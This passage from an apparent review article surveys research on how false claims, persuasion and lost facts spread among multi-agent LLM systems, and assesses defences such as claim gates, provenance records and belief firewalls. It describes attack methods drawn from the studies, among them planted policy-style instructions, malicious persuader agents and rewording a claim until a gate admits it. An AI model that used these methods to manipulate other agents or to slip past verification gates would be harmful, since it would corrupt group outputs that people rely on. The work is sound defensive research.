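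None of the added phrases contained evidence that an agent could check. Persuasive framing appears to have had a much larger effect here than in the MINT experiments, but the policy version was also phrased as an instruction. An agent that changes a data source because company policy seems to require it may be obeying an order without judging whether the claim is true. Agents can also use their own knowledge when a passage misstates a fact about the world, but they have no such knowledge of a company's policies.

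### Blocking claims that contradict the record

Xie and colleagues' remedy is a program that checks every message before it reaches the next agent. The program keeps a provenance record of where each claim came from and what supports it, and uses a claim gate that determines whether other agents may rely on the claim. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the record and sends back claims that contradict it, along with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite.

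Most new claims do neither. In Speed mode, which uses the fewest resources, the program labels these claims as uncertain and passes them on. In Balanced mode, it checks them against a knowledge base if they come from an influential agent, such as one that summarises or makes decisions. In Strict mode, it checks them all.

The table shows averages across three frameworks and the three versions of the attack. AGrail is an existing tool that blocks whole messages it classifies as unsafe, and the routing guard blocks messages sent along an unauthorised path.

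| Defence | Final product free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

AGrail and the routing guard mostly kept the claim out by preventing the team from finishing. Self-review's poor average still overstates how well it worked, because it includes the plain claim, which seldom succeeded anyway. Against the two disguised versions, self-review kept the product free of the claim in only about 6% of runs, compared with 86% for Speed and 93% for Strict.

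Speed worked surprisingly well, given that it never looks anything up. The uncertainty label may have been enough to put agents off, but it seems more likely that the false claim contradicted something already in the record, such as the data source named in the task. When the researchers removed the power to block or send back claims but kept the checking, only 3.1% of products stayed clean, about the same as with no defence (2.2%). The remedy might therefore do much less against a false claim on a subject the record doesn't yet cover.

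A mistake by the gate could also lead to more mistakes, because a false claim that it confirms becomes a standard for judging later ones. In a separate test, 80% of the claims that the small comparison model marked as supported were in fact supported. The test's percentages are consistent with a sample of only 52 claims, of which the model approved five, one of them wrongly, so its true error rate could be very different.

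### Facts that disappear during discussion

A group can also reach a misleading conclusion when its agents stop repeating the facts that count against it, even if no agent adds a false claim. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 disputed news stories. They divided the facts of each case among several agents, assigned each agent an initial yes or no, and let them discuss the case for three rounds. GPT-5 marked which facts were critical to the question and checked which ones still appeared in the agents' latest messages.

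After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts had disappeared from every agent's message. Losses were highest when GPT-4.1 agents discussed news in networks where each agent heard from only a few others. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost 22% to 38%. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 also wrote the shortest summaries, averaging 87 words against 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini, so its habit of writing briefly probably explains part of the difference.

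Brevity explains only part of the loss. GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts when they rewrote their views on the news stories three times without seeing other agents' views, and 67.8% when every agent read every other agent's views. An agent in a discussion has to fit its answers to other agents' points into the same paragraph as its own evidence. Each agent also saw only the latest messages, so a fact that every agent left out in the same round was lost permanently. Keeping the original facts in view would be a simple remedy to test.

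Wan and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a discussion of universal basic income. The agents began with specific evidence and conditions, then made increasingly general statements, and finally agreed on a conclusion that the researchers consider biased.

In a fuller laboratory transcript, agents discuss whether a Reddit user was wrong in a dispute about a holiday. The user had booked a trip abroad with a boyfriend whose passport had expired in May 2018. After several reminders and an argument or two, the user planned to say nothing more and travel alone if he missed the deadline. One agent started with six facts and answered that the user was wrong, because a couple should solve such problems together. After the first round, it still mentioned the expired passport and the money spent on the trip. After the second, it no longer mentioned the passport and wrote that it understood why "so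 many think setting boundaries was the right call". By the end, it had kept two of its six facts, picked up one from its peers, and decided that the user's choice wasn't wrong, though one last warning would be better. Across the whole group, 40% of the facts remained.

Wan and colleagues think the agent probably lost its facts and was then persuaded. The transcript fits a simpler explanation at least as well, in which the agent moved towards what it called the majority view and lost its facts in the process. Some of the missing details, such as the date on the passport, wouldn't have helped its original case much. Batra's experiments also showed that the reasons an agent writes down are poor evidence of why it changed its answer.

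Losing facts seems to affect the conclusions a group can reach. GPT-5 judged that the facts still present anywhere in the group gave a misleading picture of the case in 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. Groups also discussed clear-cut dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly from the full story, and they got 19.2% of them wrong. That figure overstates the harm from lost facts, because the agents also started with partial information and assigned opinions, and because the single model had judged every case correctly, so accuracy could only fall.

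Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreements but hardly increased the share of facts they kept. A mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents kept 59.8% of the critical facts on news stories. Groups made up of only one of these models kept 32.2%, 64.8% and 71.5%, an average of 56.2%. The mixed group's result is therefore about what one would expect from its members, though Wan and colleagues take it as a sign that diversity slows the loss of facts.

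### A false claim in a shrinking record

Wan and colleagues then gave one agent a false story instead of true facts. GPT-5 wrote each story to resemble a real news article, and the agent argued for the opposite answer from its peers. GPT-4.1 identified every story as false when it was given the full article and asked directly to check. In the group discussions, each honest GPT-4.1 agent had only part of the article. The false story appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs and in the conclusions of 37.4% of the honest agents. When the story appeared early in a discussion, the group dropped it by the end in only 12.6% of cases.

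These rates are high, given that the honest agents together had enough information to refute the claim. However, the measure was generous because it counted partial statements and implications of the story as well as the story itself. The comparison with GPT-4.1's perfect score also doesn't isolate a single cause, because the discussing agents both had less of the article and were not asked to look for falsehoods.

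Wan and colleagues say the falsehood got in because the record was losing facts. That is plausible, since an agent can't use a missing fact to rebut a false claim, but the experiment had no comparison group that kept all its facts. The falsehood may also have sped up the loss. Honest agents retained 19.3% of the critical facts with the malicious agent present, which Wan and colleagues compare with 46.5% without it. But 46.5% appears to be their result for the moral dilemmas. The matching figure for news stories is 32.2%, which makes the drop about 13 points instead of 27.

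### Influence that arrives second-hand

A persuader doesn't need to reach every agent if others pass on its message. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) examines this in simulated social networks. The researchers copied who followed whom in five Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts and replaced each account with a language model agent. One agent promoted a policy statement for ten rounds, sometimes against a second agent that opposed it. The others could post, comment, repost or do nothing. The researchers completed 4,400 runs, using 55 statements and four models from OpenAI and Google.

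After every round, each listener rated the statement on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings using the model's own probabilities. They also logged who wrote each message that agents saw and how it reached them. When two persuaders competed, seeing a persuader's own posts reliably predicted a change of opinion in the next round. Seeing posts passed on by other agents had a smaller but measurable association with opinion change. Agents that amplified a persuader's message had usually moved towards it first, so each new supporter could become another source.

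An agent that receives a repost can mistake it for a second person's opinion. The repost is a mild form of claimed consensus, though the agents that produce it were not instructed to persuade anyone.

More connections didn't always help the message spread. With a single persuader, 22% to 52% of listeners in the densest network moved noticeably towards the persuader's position, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. Other agents' posts may have crowded the persuader's posts out of the limited feed. With two persuaders the pattern reversed, and opinions tended to end near the view the model held before the simulation began. But only one of the five networks was dense, so something else about it may explain the differences.

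The simulation concerns opinions on policy and includes no false facts to correct. Changes in opinion may also last longer than they otherwise would, because the prompt for each listener included that listener's current opinion. The researchers treat the link between exposure and opinion as an association and don't claim it is causal.

### A forged report that the agents rejected

Discussion can also expose a false account. *ARGORA* (2026), a paper about a system for structured debate, includes a laboratory case in which three agents running on a small model, Qwen3 14B, examined a fabricated report of a cyberattack. They noticed several small inconsistencies. For example, the report blamed the ransomware group BlackSuit but described a custom data-theft program that didn't match the group's usual tools. The agents concluded that the report was fake, while two larger models working alone,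 GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found its detail convincing and judged it real.

This is a single case chosen to demonstrate the system, and a group inclined to call everything fake would also have got it right. It differs from the other cases in a way that may matter, because the forged report contained details that the agents could check against one another and against what they knew about the attackers. Xie's agents were given a notice about a data source and had no such material to compare it with.

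### Why such cases are hard to find

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a company running a group of agents usually doesn't know which claim is false or where it entered, and the group's agreement gives no sign of trouble. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) measured how often agreement hid errors in an archived research pipeline, where four AI systems had searched company filings for limits that lenders place on borrowers. Other models then read a sample of the filings in full. They found a limit in 138 of the 140 filings where all four systems had reported one, and in 16 of the 220 where all four had reported none. None of those 16 errors came from simply overlooking a clause in the material the systems had, so asking them to look at it again would probably not have helped. These errors didn't spread through conversation, but if a false claim had spread to every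 agent that way, their agreement would look the same.

Reading the conversation may not reveal the change either. In the simulated social network, agents rarely mentioned that their opinion had shifted, even when the ratings showed that it had. Xie and colleagues' program can replay old message logs to find where a claim started, but only if the logs preserve the links between claims and sources.

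If those links are missing, a model used to trace a false claim may invent them. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) tested whether models could reconstruct what an agent had done from its saved records. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered a question about the retrieved content correctly in all 64 control cases. The researchers also withheld the information that connected the agent's citations to its sources. In 28 cases that required this information, Sonnet made 26 assertions that the records couldn't support.

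## Defences that restrict which claims may change beliefs

A claim gate splits each message into claims, checks the support for each one, and lets only the claims that pass change a belief stored outside the model. A warning in the prompt leaves each agent to decide how to react to a message, while a gate makes part of that decision for it. The message checker that Xie and colleagues placed between agents was a claim gate, but it protected a list of confirmed claims, whereas most of the systems below store beliefs with adjustable strengths.

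A language model's next answer depends on everything in its prompt, including a peer's tone and how often the peer has repeated itself. But a belief stored outside the model as a number changes only when a fixed rule changes it, so a developer can look up which claim moved it and by how much. For full protection, the agent's vote must also come from the stored belief, because the original messages can still sway an agent that reads them before it answers.

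### The steps of the Belief Engine

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in detail in *Belief Engine*. They built it to simulate how people change their minds in a discussion, not to resist manipulation. Each agent's stance on one proposition, such as "We should introduce compulsory voting", is a number from −1 (against) to +1 (for). The agent starts with a stock of arguments, called seeds, and handles each new message in five steps.

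A language model first extracts the claims in the message and marks each as for or against the proposition. The engine then gives each claim a strength from 0 to 1 and looks for near-duplicates among the stored claims on the same side, using numerical representations of their meaning. If the closest match is similar enough, only the stronger of the two claims stays active. In the third step, the engine stores the claim with its strength and source. It keeps the weaker duplicate for inspection but no longer counts it. The fourth step recalculates the stance from all active claims:

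L = Σ p ln(1 + sγ), stance = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1.

Here p is +1 for a claim in favour and −1 for a claim against, and s is the claim's strength. For a seed, γ is the anchoring setting, which determines how firmly the agent holds its starting view. For a later claim, γ is the uptake setting, which determines how much new claims count. L is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the proposition, so each claim in favour multiplies the odds by 1 + sγ and each claim against divides them by the same factor.

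In the last step, the model writes a reply. Its prompt contains the recent conversation, a selection of stored arguments from both sides, and an instruction that describes the new stance.

### One claim in three wordings

Suppose an agent starts with three arguments for compulsory voting, each with a strength of 0.8, and both anchoring and uptake are 0.5. Each argument multiplies the odds by 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.4. The odds are then 1.4³, or 2.74, which gives a stance of +0.47.

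A peer now objects that people who are forced to vote choose at random. It rewords this claim in each of the next two rounds, saying first that compulsory turnout fills ballot boxes with careless votes and then that citizens who don't care will tick any box. Each of the three wordings has a strength of 0.8.

| Times the agent has heard the claim | Stance without merging | Stance with merging |
|---|---|---|
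| 0 | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| 1 | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| 2 | +0.17 | +0.32 |
| 3 | 0.00 | +0.32 |

An agent that receives the same objection in three different wordings loses its view unless the wordings are merged into one objection. Once they are merged, the second and third wordings have no effect. Yang and colleagues confirmed this in a controlled test, in which repeating equivalent evidence three or five times did not change the agent's stance.

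The protection depends on how similar two claims must be to count as one. Yang and colleagues set the threshold between 0.60 and 0.85 in different experiments, where 1 is the highest possible similarity. A loose paraphrase counts as a new argument if the threshold is high, and two different arguments about the same subject may count as one if it is low. Even when merging works, the engine keeps whichever version scores higher, so a persuader can keep rewording a claim until one version scores well.

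Merging also ignores who made the claim. Two agents that discovered the same fact independently count once, just like one agent that repeats itself. The engine therefore discards independent agreement, which is evidence, along with repetition.

When a stronger wording replaced a weaker one, an older version of the software marked the weaker one as inactive but failed to remove its effect on the stance. Yang and colleagues used this version to test the uptake and anchoring settings. After 15 rounds of counter-arguments, a GPT-4o-mini agent ended with a stance of +0.81 when uptake was 0.2 and −0.49 when it was 1.0. The settings therefore work as intended, but neither distinguishes good claims from bad ones. Lowering uptake equally weakens a sound correction and an unsupported claim of the same strength.

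### Influence that is visible but not necessarily justified

The Belief Engine doesn't check whether anything supports a claim. The model that extracts claims is instructed to take "ANY stated reason, belief, anecdote, concern, rhetorical question, or personal feeling" that serves to persuade, and to ignore only filler such as greetings. This makes sense for simulating human discussion, where anecdotes do change minds, but as a defence it would let in most unsupported claims. The model is also instructed to turn rhetorical questions into clear claims, so an insinuation could be recorded as an assertion.

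A good strength score could still stop weak claims from having much effect. Yang and colleagues compared the engine's scores with people's ratings of the same arguments. Scores from a language model barely correlated with the ratings (0.09), while scores from a classifier trained on similar ratings correlated strongly (0.72). But people rated the quality of the arguments, so a well-written falsehood might rate highly.

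Splitting messages into claims gives long messages an advantage. In one experiment, the engine extracted an average of 6.34 claims per message, and each new claim could move the stance. A persuader can therefore gain more from several weak claims than from one strong claim. With an uptake of 0.5, six different claims with a strength of 0.4 multiply the odds by 1.2⁶, or about 3.0, while a single claim of maximum strength multiplies them by 1.5.

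The engine also made agents agree more. Pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents started at +0.75 and −0.75 and debated for 15 rounds. A separate copy of the model then rated the stances in their replies. The average gap between their stances was 0.53 with the engine and 1.12 when a prompt instead asked agents to reconsider after each message. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller gap doesn't mean better reasoning. In a group answering factual questions, agents could agree on wrong answers more often.

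It is also unclear how well an agent's replies follow its stored stance under pressure. When Yang and colleagues assigned stances directly, another model's ratings of the replies closely matched the assigned stances (a correlation of 0.96). But the prompts in that test contained no conversation, whereas an agent in a debate also sees its peer's recent messages. Forceful wording in those messages could affect its reply even if the engine gives the claims little weight.

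The engine does provide an audit trail. If an agent turns against compulsory voting, a developer can see which claims changed its stance, remove one, and recalculate. The same rule explains changes in human opinion less well. Yang and colleagues applied it to records of 2,495 people who gave their opinions before and after an online discussion. Of the 1,116 who changed their minds, 400 moved against the arguments the engine had extracted.

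### The Cognitive Firewall

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose checking the support for a claim before it can change an agent's beliefs. A language model turns each message into a proposed change of belief and lists the passages meant to justify it. Other software traces the sources to their origin, so five messages that quote the same web page count as one piece of evidence. A component called the Cognitive Firewall then accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it.

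If the evidence passes a minimum standard, the largest change the firewall allows is

scale × evidence quality × (1 − uncertainty) × (1 − pressure).

Scale is a fixed setting, and the other quantities run from 0 to 1. Uncertainty is how unsure the agent is about the claim. Pressure measures cues such as urgency, emotional framing, appeals to authority and unsupported repetition. Suppose the scale is 1 and a message would otherwise raise a belief by 0.5. With evidence quality of 0.3, uncertainty of 0.2 and pressure of 0.6, the limit is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4, so the belief rises by only about 0.10. With the same uncertainty but evidence quality of 0.9 and pressure of 0.1, the limit is about 0.65, so the belief rises by the full 0.5.

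The formula lets an unsure agent change its belief less than a confident one, even though an unsure agent usually has more reason to listen to others. In the second case, raising uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the limit from 0.65 to 0.16. The formula also lowers the limit for a true and well-supported warning if it sounds urgent. With evidence quality of 0.9, uncertainty of 0.2 and pressure of 0.9, the limit is 0.07.

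Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with simulations, but they chose how the simulated beliefs respond to attacks, so the results largely follow from their assumptions. They also tested prototypes on real models, though never in a debating or voting group. Without a defence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave unsafe replies to 67.9% of 1,013 deceptive requests that combined text and images. The firewall reduced this to 8.2% but wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless cases. In a test of attacks on an agent's choice of tools, the firewall stopped every attack, but so did a plain list of trusted tools.

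The most relevant test gave a GPT-4o-mini agent proposed updates over four rounds. In the attacks, several sources shared a hidden origin, one source kept repeating itself, a trusted source gradually changed its meaning, or small steps pushed a belief further than the evidence justified. The table shows how many of the 240 attacks changed the stored belief and how many of the 219 harmless updates the defence blocked.

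| Defence | Attacks that changed the belief | Harmless updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 0% |
| List of verified origins | 10.0% | 0% |
| Classifier that uses provenance | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| Firewall without checks on shared origins and accumulated change | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full firewall | 0% | 0% |

Without the checks on shared origins and accumulated change, the firewall did no better than no defence. Its other checks, including those on evidence and pressure, stopped nothing, partly because Li and colleagues gave the attacks and the harmless updates matching levels of evidence and declared reliability. The test is good evidence for tracking where claims come from and how far a belief has already moved, but not for detecting persuasive wording.

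The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the attacks were the kinds these checks are designed to detect. The checks rely on a register of sources, and Li and colleagues leave testing them against forged sources and a corrupted register to future work.

### Claims that rest on weak assumptions

A claim may look well argued and still depend on an unchecked assumption. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) make agents write out what their claims depend on. Each agent divides its position into definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, gives each part a strength from 0 to 1, and lists which parts support which.

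No claim may be stronger than the weakest part it depends on. If a claim rests on evidence rated 0.9 and an assumption rated 0.4, its strength can't exceed 0.4, and a successful attack on the assumption weakens every claim built on it. In Xie and colleagues' software team, a design and its code might both depend on one outdated notice. The rule could have helped by limiting both to the notice's strength, but only if the agents had declared the dependency and rated the notice low.

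The strength of the whole position is

average strength of its claims × n / (n + 1),

where n is the number of claims. One claim rated 0.9 gives 0.45, while four claims rated 0.6 give 0.48. As in the Belief Engine, several mediocre reasons can count for more than one good one.

Agents challenge specific parts of each other's positions, and a separate model, the adjudicator, scores each challenge and the reply. If the challenge outscores the reply by a large enough margin, the defender must weaken part of its position. Agents can't strengthen existing parts on their own authority, which removes one advantage of sounding confident. The results depend heavily on the adjudicator's standards.

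Giovannelli and Kent showed this with o4-mini agents that debated whether free will exists. When the adjudicator judged only by logic, an agent with an empiricist outlook did better. When it judged only by ethics, an agent that believed in the supernatural did better with similar arguments. Giovannelli and Kent chose questions without an agreed answer, so their experiments can't show whether the structure makes a group more accurate.

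### Arguments scored against a source

Checking a claim is easier if the evidence is a short text that every agent can read. *SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses debate to identify names and relationships in sentences. If one agent labels "Amazon" as an organisation and another labels it as a person, each writes an argument that states its claim, quotes evidence from the sentence, explains how the evidence supports the claim, and adds background and a possible objection. A separate scoring model rates how well the sentence supports each argument, and only the two highest-rated arguments enter the debate.

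The system keeps two tallies for each label, one for support and one for refutation, and its confidence in a label is the supporting share of the total. In each round, the opposing agent attacks the quoted evidence and the explanation. The scoring model compares the attack with the text it targets and produces a score from 0 to 1. In the first round, the score is added to the refuting tally, and one minus the score is added to the supporting tally. Later rounds give less weight to parts that earlier attacks have weakened.

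Suppose "person" starts with tallies of 2.8 and 1.2, which give a confidence of 70%, and "organisation" starts with 2.4 and 1.6, which give 60%. The attack on "person" scores 0.8 and the attack on "organisation" scores 0.3. The tallies for "person" become 3.0 and 2.0, or 60%, and those for "organisation" become 3.1 and 1.9, or 62%, so "organisation" now has the higher confidence. The calculation does not use an agent's stated confidence.

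Huang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses items or adds wrong ones. In the version with separate agents for different labels, removing the debate lowered F1 on all four tests, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the scoring model from that of the structured arguments, and it included no deliberately misleading agent.

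Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring model's mistakes can carry through to the final confidence. The scoring model also chooses which two arguments enter the debate, so if it ranks the right label third, no agent defends that label.

### Carrying a claim's status from agent to agent

Agents that have no source to check a claim against can still keep a note that it is unsupported. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested whether agents keep such notes when they pass claims on. It used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim passed through five agents in sequence, and each agent wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next without having anything to verify the claim against.

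In the baseline runs, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other runs, each agent also received a provenance record with the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to pass the record on. The five agents ran either all on the same model or on five different models in a fixed order. The table compares the last agent's output with the original claim.

| | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
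|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Share of details that are unsupported additions | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |

In the baseline runs with a single model, the first summary changed the meaning of 25% of the claims, and the next four raised this to only 37%. The chain of five models changed claims much more, but this may have been due to particular models rather than to mixing models. The share of claims that kept their meaning fell from 79% to 42% when Mistral, the fourth model, rewrote them.

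The provenance record may not be the only reason claims stayed stable. Agents with a record returned the claim in a labelled field of a structured file, while the others wrote ordinary text. A model filling in a labelled field may simply copy the claim. Running the test with the same file format but no provenance information would show how much the record itself contributed.

The models also didn't always pass on the whole record. Mistral did so in only 64.6% of cases. Granite, which came next, passed on everything it received in 99.9% of cases, but the record it received may already have been incomplete.

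Cao and Dou say that their framework neither verifies claims nor blocks them. It could even help an unsupported claim spread, because a claim that might otherwise have been garbled or contradicted reaches the last agent intact. The record makes a group safer only if agents give less weight to claims marked as unsupported. The experiment didn't test whether they do, because no agent had to decide what to believe.

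### When the gate makes the same mistakes as the agents

Most of these gates use a language model to extract claims, judge support or both. If that model shares the agents' misconceptions, it will tend to approve their errors. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied a panel that could serve as a gate. The panel consisted of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. They read a claim and some evidence and discussed for two rounds whether the evidence supported it.

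The table shows how well the panel would work as a gate. The last column can be calculated from Ji's accuracy figures because half the examples in each test were supported.

| Test | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia facts with subtle edits) | 76% | 94% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 63% | 91% |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 87% | 79% |
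| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 80% | 82% |
| RAGTruth (text based on retrieved documents) | 77% | 55% |
| Four WiCE claims joined together | 4% | 97% |

On RAGTruth, the panel failed to reject almost half of the unsupported text, and rewriting the agents' instructions helped only a little. In a separate set of 120 examples, the panel got 49 wrong under every version of the instructions that Ji tried. The agents' errors were strongly correlated, and their second-round arguments mostly repeated points from the first round. Even judgements made with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time.

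Ji also compared the panel with a single judge. On VitaminC, the panel scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-5 mini and 1.3 points lower than a reasoning model working alone. The comparison doesn't show whether discussion helped, because the judge ran on a different model from the panel.

When agents share a gate, one mistake by the gate can also lead all of them to accept a false claim. Suppose seven agents each have their own gate, and each gate independently admits a false claim 10% of the time. At least four agents will admit the claim in about 0.3% of cases. If all seven use the same gate, they will all admit it in 10% of cases. Gates that run on different models would reduce this risk, but probably not to 0.3%, since Kohli found that models from different developers share many errors.

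### Whether a model's approval counts as evidence

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that a claim doesn't become better justified just because it has passed through a tool. Suppose an agent suspects that a task is risky and consults a tool called "risk expert", which is really another language model. The tool answers "high risk". The software records this as a tool result, as it would a sensor reading, and the agent then cites it as evidence. The guess now looks like a fact, although nobody has observed anything new. The same thing happens when a second agent "validates" a claim and the system adds its approval to the evidence.

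Romanchuk and Bondar argue that better models can't solve this problem, because it comes from how the software classifies results. They propose labelling each tool by what it does. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, return information about the outside world. Computation tools transform observations by fixed rules, such as sorting them. Generators, which include all language models, produce statements that the software should never treat as observations.

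Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is theoretical and untested by experiment, and much of the conclusion follows from their definitions. They count a claim as better justified only if a step adds new observations or validated rules of inference, so a model's opinion can never make a claim better justified. That seems too strict, because a model's approval is evidence if the model approves supported claims more often than unsupported ones. On WiCE, approval from Ji's panel more than quadrupled the odds that a claim was supported. On RAGTruth, it may have multiplied them by only 1.7. A gate should therefore weight approval according to the checker's measured accuracy and not treat it as an independent observation.

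Labelling tools as observers also doesn't stop false documents. A web search counts as an observer, but it shows only that a page contains a certain sentence. If that sentence is false, as in the planted passages that Becker and colleagues used, the system would treat it as an observation.

### True claims that a strict gate keeps out

A defence that requires evidence will also exclude true claims whose evidence isn't readily available. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) describes VerifyAgent, a system that checks research hypotheses against published papers. It marks a claim as supported only if it can attach a short verbatim quote from a paper's abstract.

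Eze tested the system and several simpler versions on 40 hypotheses about language models. Each version resolved only 12.5% to 18.8% of the open claims. Eze attributes this to qualified findings in abstracts, a cautious model, and questions on which scientists disagree. The hypotheses had no agreed answers, so it is unclear how often the system was right to leave a claim unresolved.

Requiring a quotation didn't guarantee support either, because even a genuine quotation can fail to support the claim it accompanies. An automatic audit classed 21.7% of the evidence as hallucinated, compared with 25.9% for a single model that criticised its own work, and the difference could easily be due to chance. On average, the audit gave only a 34% probability that an excerpt implied the claim attached to it, though Eze notes that the auditing model sometimes gave valid paraphrases low scores.

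Ji's panel also rejected many supported claims, including 37% of those in SciFact. It accepted only 4% of the passages that combined four supported claims. Had it judged the four claims separately, it would have accepted all four about 40% of the time, assuming the 80% acceptance rate from WiCE and independent errors. This is a good reason to split messages before checking them, but about 60% of fully supported four-claim messages would still lose at least one claim.

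Li and colleagues measured the trade-off by adjusting their firewall's threshold in the test with deceptive requests.

| Share of harmless cases the firewall was allowed to block | Harmless cases it blocked in new tests | Deceptive requests that still produced unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 67.9% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| 25% | 18.7% | 1.8% |

The firewall gave no protection at the 1% setting, where the rate of unsafe replies was 67.9%, the same as without any defence. The 5% setting prevented most of the unsafe replies and blocked a modest number of harmless cases. Raising the setting from 10% to 25% prevented few additional unsafe replies but more than quadrupled the number of harmless cases blocked.

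In a debate, a strict gate could block claims from the one agent that is right, particularly if that agent has read a document its peers can't see. Li and colleagues' firewall can hold a doubtful claim for later checking instead of rejecting it. But if the group votes before anyone finds the evidence, holding the claim has the same effect on the vote as rejecting it.

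## Trials of other defences: training, limits on peer influence and changes to the vote

Besides claim gates, developers can train agents to respond differently to peers, control which peers they hear from, or change how the group combines its answers. Any of these could also make agents ignore good corrections, so the helpful flips a defence prevents matter as much as the harmful ones.

### Training agents when to yield

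A model trained only to resist persuasion can't learn much from its peers. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) therefore trained models on examples of both resisting and yielding. To create the examples, they had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several replies following different instructions, such as to argue logically, appeal to emotion or accept the other's view. Each reply led to several more, producing a tree of possible conversations. A reply scored one point if its answer was right, plus the scores of the replies that followed it.

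In the paper's example, an agent has correctly said that Shirley Bassey recorded three James Bond themes, and its peer suggests Paul McCartney. A reply that keeps Bassey scores three points, one for its own answer and two for correct answers later on, while a reply that switches to McCartney scores nothing. Training makes the better reply in each such pair more likely. In other pairs, the agent starts out wrong and the better reply accepts the correction. The researchers balanced the two kinds of pair and called the method persuasion-balanced training.

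Three models were tested on new conversations. In half of these, an agent with the right answer received a wrong claim, and in the other half an agent with a wrong answer received a correction.

| Model and training | Right after a wrong claim | Right after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral 7B, resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral 7B, balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
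| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Balanced training improved both resistance and the rate of helpful answer changes in the Llama models. In Mistral, it doubled resistance but lowered the rate of helpful changes by 6 points. Training only to resist lowered that rate by about 40 points or more in every model.

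A test without corrections would have wrongly favoured resist-only training over balanced training. When another model argued for falsehoods over several rounds, Llama 70B adopted them 60.8% of the time without either kind of training. Balanced training cut this to 22.7%, and resist-only training to 15.1%.

Using the balanced model also made a team's accuracy depend less on which model spoke first. An untrained Llama 70B and an untrained 8B model averaged 78.5% on StrategyQA when the smaller model spoke first, but 73.2% when the larger one did. The first speaker is also the first to respond to its peer's answer, so the larger model was then the first to be swayed. With a balanced 70B model, the averages were 77.7% and 78.5% respectively. Training therefore removed the drop in accuracy when the larger model spoke first, but did not raise the best average above 78.5%.

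Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made a balanced Llama 8B agent switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and its peer's predicted about 96% of its decisions, and the confidence expressed in the messages had no significant effect. This suggests that a confident tone alone may not sway the agent, but it could still accept a false claim that it already rates as plausible.

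### Diverse starting answers and trained confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make two changes to debate in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. The first, which needs no training, is to draw ten answers from a model and start the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one right answer at the start rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama 3.1 8B.

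This selection discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the debate starts with all three wrong answers and only two right ones. A false claim that appears once in the ten would probably be selected too. The researchers' proof that diversity helps assumes that debates with more distinct starting answers are at least as likely to succeed as those with fewer. In ordinary debates, the correlation between diversity and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

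The second change uses reinforcement learning to train agents to report their confidence accurately and to use their peers' reports. Each agent receives one reward for a right answer and another for accurate confidence. If w is its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the second reward is proportional to ln(w) when the agent is right and ln(1 − w) when it is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time averages −0.61 if it reports 0.7 and −0.93 if it reports 0.95, so overstating its confidence lowers its average reward.

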